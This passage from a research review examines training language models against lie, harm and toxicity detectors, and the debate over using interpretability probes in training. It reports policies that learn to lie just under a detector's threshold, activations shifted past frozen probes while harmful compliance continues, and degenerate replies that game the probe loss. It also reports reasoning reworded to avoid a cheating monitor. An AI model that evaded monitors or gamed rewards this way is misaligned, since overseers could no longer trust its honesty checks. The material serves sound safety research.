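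Yet at β = 0.1 the policies trained with good detectors were mostly honest. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or the learned reward for undetected lies was much lower than intended. Cundy and Gleave favour the second explanation for the 90% detector, since the reward model had seen few undetected lies. Either way, a developer who looks only at the final honesty rate would overestimate the penalty's effect. A better reward model, or ten times as much training, might produce lies at the same β. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of β, so strong regularization may not be practical for the largest models.

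### False alarms and other warning signs

In the main experiments, a false alarm only adds the cost of an expensive reviewer. The reviewer confirms that the reply is truthful, and the reply still earns a reward of 1. The refund machine has no such reviewer, so a flagged honest reply ends the episode with no reward.

Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary version without the second review, so a flagged truthful reply also earned −1. When the detector caught 50% to 90% of lies, the results were similar to those with the review. Above 90%, deception rose again, and one policy trained with a 95% detector lied far more than the others. A detector that catches nearly all lies also flags many honest replies, and these extra labels may have taught the reward model more about what the detector reacts to. Raising the detector's true positive rate may therefore help a reward machine only up to a point.

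The frozen detector remained useful for monitoring, although the policies had learned to evade it. One detector had caught 57% of the lies in the data, and 93% of the replies from the final policy trained against it were lies. Most of these lies scored just below the threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. A developer could therefore compare the scores of new replies with those of known honest ones, and treat a cluster just below the threshold as a warning.

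### Training the activations themselves

Cundy and Gleave's detector labels text, so the policy can evade it only by changing what it writes. If a detector uses the policy's own activations instead, the policy can also evade it when training changes those activations without changing its behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from a team in Zurich and Tübingen, shows this clearly. A probe gives each token of a reply a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. The policy writes its own replies, and training then adjusts it to reduce

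average over tokens of Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k),

where k runs over the probes if there are several. The loss is zero once every probe scores every token at −1 or below. Gradients pass through the probe, so each update receives exact information about how to move the activations. A KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones.

For harm, the team used a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed, and Mistral 7B, whose developers had never trained it to refuse. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of how usefully a model complies with such requests, stayed above 0.40. Activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together until both groups were on the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary, though the groups were still as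 easy to tell apart as before.

When the team kept fitting the probe to the current model after every step, harmfulness dropped substantially and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. By the end, the updated probes had rotated by up to about 90°. Refitting the probe from scratch each time worked about as well.

For each update, the team recomputed activations for the same 1,500 labelled texts and collected no new labels. The probe could therefore adapt to changes in the model's activations, but it learned nothing about kinds of replies missing from those texts.

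For honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked plainly. One prompt asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote the article and cited invented whistleblowers, while a trained version answered that the evidence for the animal was overwhelming.

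| Detector | MASK honesty |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

This is encouraging, because the probes were built from a different set of lies, which a prompt instructs the model to tell. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team selected checkpoints partly by their scores on the same 100 prompts, and a score based on that many prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. The detailed comparison with frozen probes comes from the harm experiments, so the honesty results don't show how much of the gain came from updating the probes.

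### Evasive and broken answers

A model can lower a probe's loss without giving a good answer. In the harm experiments, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the models trained with updated probes, measured at the selected checkpoints. Asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and a large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text. One reply to a request for fake customer reviews was an introduction followed by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on past 60.

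These replies are harmless, so the fall in the harmfulness score is real. But a list of numbers would not satisfy a customer who asked a legitimate question, and the benchmark for harmful requests doesn't score a clear refusal higher than nonsense. In the honesty experiments, by contrast, the team found the MASK replies coherent and relevant, and the improvements came from challenging false premises or admitting facts that the original model concealed.

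The team also tested whether the models could still be monitored after training. New linear probes, fitted after training, separated harmful from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Probes for honesty scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. The trained models evidently still represented both properties in a form that a simple probe can read.

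This test is less demanding than it may appear because it applies the probes to held-out texts from the dataset, not to the replies that the trained models had learned to write. On MASK lies, new probes reached 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Training therefore removed little of the ability to detect such lies, but that ability was weak to begin with. In another check, a new probe gave the word "bomb" its highest scores in a harmless recipe, so it responds partly to the topic rather than to harm.

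### Sycophancy, toxicity and false claims

Papadatos and Freedman had already used a probe this way in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They looked inside the reward model for signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. They subtracted a penalty for these signs from the reward, and optimizing the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. Because the probe reads the reward model's activations, the policy can again affect the score only by changing what it writes.

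Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two methods on the small model Gemma-3-1B. In the first, the starting model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, a probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and the model was then trained on these pairs with DPO. This reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead of the probe reduced them to 11%, but the same classifier also measured the result.

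Surprisingly, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.926 after the model was trained on the probe's choices and 0.770 after it was trained on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their activations gives the model an incentive to keep the relevant distinctions. They used one random seed and describe the results as noisy, so their explanation is best treated as a hypothesis.

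In their second method, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing activations that a frozen probe scored as toxic, with gradients passing through the probe. Training without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies on 100 test prompts from 22% to 38%, while training with it raised the share to 35%, a difference of three replies. The frozen probe became slightly worse at detecting toxicity, but a new probe worked well, which fits the shift in activations that the Zurich and Tübingen team found.

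In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct false claims. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model then chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes reward good retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the trained model's text. The probes had learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, at about a hundredth of the cost.

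The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it depends on using probes and corrections alongside the trained policy. The corrections themselves account for 13 of the 58 points. Inserting them into the answer accounts for another 35, because it made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Without probes or corrections, the trained policy made 10% fewer false claims. It made almost as many claims in total as before, so this reduction didn't come simply from making fewer claims.

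Prasad and colleagues found no sign of evasion after 360 training steps. They argue that learning to correct claims was easier for the policy than fooling the probes, but add that this may change with further optimization. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The team checked many of these by hand, but an error common to both could still hide some evasion. A false claim made in good faith isn't a lie, so the result supports a *false statement* proposition better than a *lie* proposition.

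### What differs between the experiments

These studies seem to disagree about whether frozen detectors are safe, but they use them very differently.

| Experiment | Who wrote the text that the policy learns from | Whose activations the detector reads | Gradients pass through the detector | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, with DPO | other models | original model | no | frozen |
| Lies, with GRPO | the policy | original model | no | frozen |
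| Toxicity, with DPO | starting model | starting model | no | frozen |
| Toxicity, with a penalty | people | the policy | yes | frozen |
| False claims | the policy | starting model | no | frozen |
| Harm and honesty | the policy | the policy | yes | frozen or updated |

The policy can explore more when it generates its own training text. Under DPO, it can learn only from the fixed set of undetected lies in the data. Under GRPO, it can try a new wording, receive a high score and try more like it. However, a shop that used DPO on last month's conversations, deployed the new agent and then trained again on this month's conversations would gradually let the agent explore too.

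If the detector reads the policy's own activations, the policy may be able to hide a lie by changing only those activations. It can't do this if the detector reads a frozen copy of the model, because the same words in the same context always get the same score. But using a frozen copy loses some of a probe's appeal, because the copy may not represent what the trained policy "knew" when it wrote the reply, especially if the policy has learned new ways of deceiving customers.

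Training can teach a policy to evade a probe more directly when gradients pass through the probe, because it can change the activations behind a reply before the policy has ever produced an undetected lie. A policy that only receives a score has to produce such a lie before training can reinforce it. A yes-or-no label in a reward machine provides no gradient, so the refund agent would learn only from scores, like the GRPO policies.

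Only two comparisons change one of these factors and keep the rest nearly the same. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with GRPO on the same labels, although GRPO also needs a reward model. The Zurich and Tübingen team compared frozen and updated probes. The other differences in results could have many causes, such as toxicity being much easier to recognize than lies.

### Whether to train on these signals at all

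Some researchers object to any training against detectors. Zvi Mowshowitz argued against it in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarizes the position as the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals. The concern is that people need some way to check a model after training. If a lie detector was used to train the model, a clean result could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to evade the detector.

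Training against a monitor has a precedent in work on models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), as Cundy and Gleave describe it, Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes a practice of hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. Graders that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward it for looking innocent.

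Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, defends research on this kind of training without claiming that frontier developers should use it. He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no principled reason to allow optimizing outputs but never internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model's good behaviour should not depend on knowing that it is being watched.

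He also questions how much is gained at present by keeping interpretability out of training. It would be valuable as an untouched test, but he doesn't yet trust any lie detector, and he regards developers' use of interpretability in safety reports as experimental. He argues that training usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn, so if honest behaviour is easy to learn, a detector may only need to be robust enough to make evasion harder. Prasad and colleagues' result is consistent with this, as is the honesty of Cundy and Gleave's policies when the detectors were good.

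A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the objection depends on having a held-out detector. If a model misbehaves after training on its outputs, an auditor can still examine its reasoning and activations. After training on the activations, the auditor may have nothing left to examine. The commenter also feared that laboratories would adopt a useful technique unless someone first proved that it caused evasion, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Someone in the discussion replied that interpretability includes many tools, and that a model that evades linear probes may not evade others.

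Nanda was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work. Goodfire promotes interpretability, under the name *intentional design*, as a way to shape what a model learns from each training example, so it benefits commercially if people come to accept the practice. Nanda thought the practice would be too much trouble to add to frontier model training soon, while a commenter estimated that adding it would take a few days.

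Nanda worries more about training against updated detectors than frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, one can probably fit a new one, but repeated refitting may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. In later experiments from Zurich and Tübingen, new probes worked after training against either frozen or updated probes. The result for updated probes runs contrary to Nanda's fear, though some later layers became harder to read when the team fitted new probes from scratch at every step. These runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, so they don't show what would happen over thousands.

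A developer could accept part of both arguments by using one detector for the reward and keeping a different kind of detector out of training. Choosing which to keep out would involve a tradeoff, because the most accurate detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests on models fine-tuned to lie was a judge that read the models' reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from its graders.

### What a temporal specification would change

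All of these experiments score single replies or single claims. In the refund machine, false alarms add up over the steps, so a high true positive rate brings many more of them per episode than it would for a single reply. The table uses Cundy and Gleave's detector and assumes independent errors over an honest episode of 20 steps.

| False positive rate per reply | Lies caught | Honest episodes without a false alarm |
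|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% | 98% |
| 1% | about 91% | 82% |
| above 10% | above 99% | below 12% |

A shop that wanted to reward nearly all honest episodes would choose the first row, but that detector's true positive rate was near the point where GRPO policies began to lie. Policies stayed mostly honest at the second row's rate, but that setting would deny reward to almost a fifth of honest episodes. The original experiment avoided this trade-off by using expensive reviewers, and the shop could avoid it with the staff check suggested earlier for reported lies.

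Longer episodes can also make deception less likely to succeed. Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies and an agent needs to get three past it to close a case. If the agent lies at random, it succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if it has learned a style that evades the detector 95% of the time, it succeeds in 86% of cases. That style may be harder to find in longer episodes, because the reward comes only at the end and one caught lie cancels it. None of the experiments measured how much this slows the search.

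Cundy and Gleave's setup also has different incentives, since it rewards an undetected lie more than the truth even when both answer the question equally well. The refund machine gives a reward of 1 for either, provided that the case closes, so a lie helps the agent only when it makes closing more likely or avoids false alarms.

Updating a detector during training would also change the reward machine's labels. An episode that succeeded early in training might fail under a later version of L̂, so stored rewards would be out of date and the developer would have to rerun the machine on the old conversations. If the update changed the label of an early step, the machine could take a different path through the rest of the episode.

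The probe loss that the Zurich and Tübingen team used reaches zero only when every token is on the harmless side by a margin, so it is already a graded version of G ¬harm within a single reply. It has no equivalent of F done on harmful requests, which may help explain the broken answers, since a reply that counts past 60 does no harm. Adding F done would withhold the reward from such replies if the *done* detector rejected them. It might not, since some of the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests accepted bare punctuation as a correct answer.
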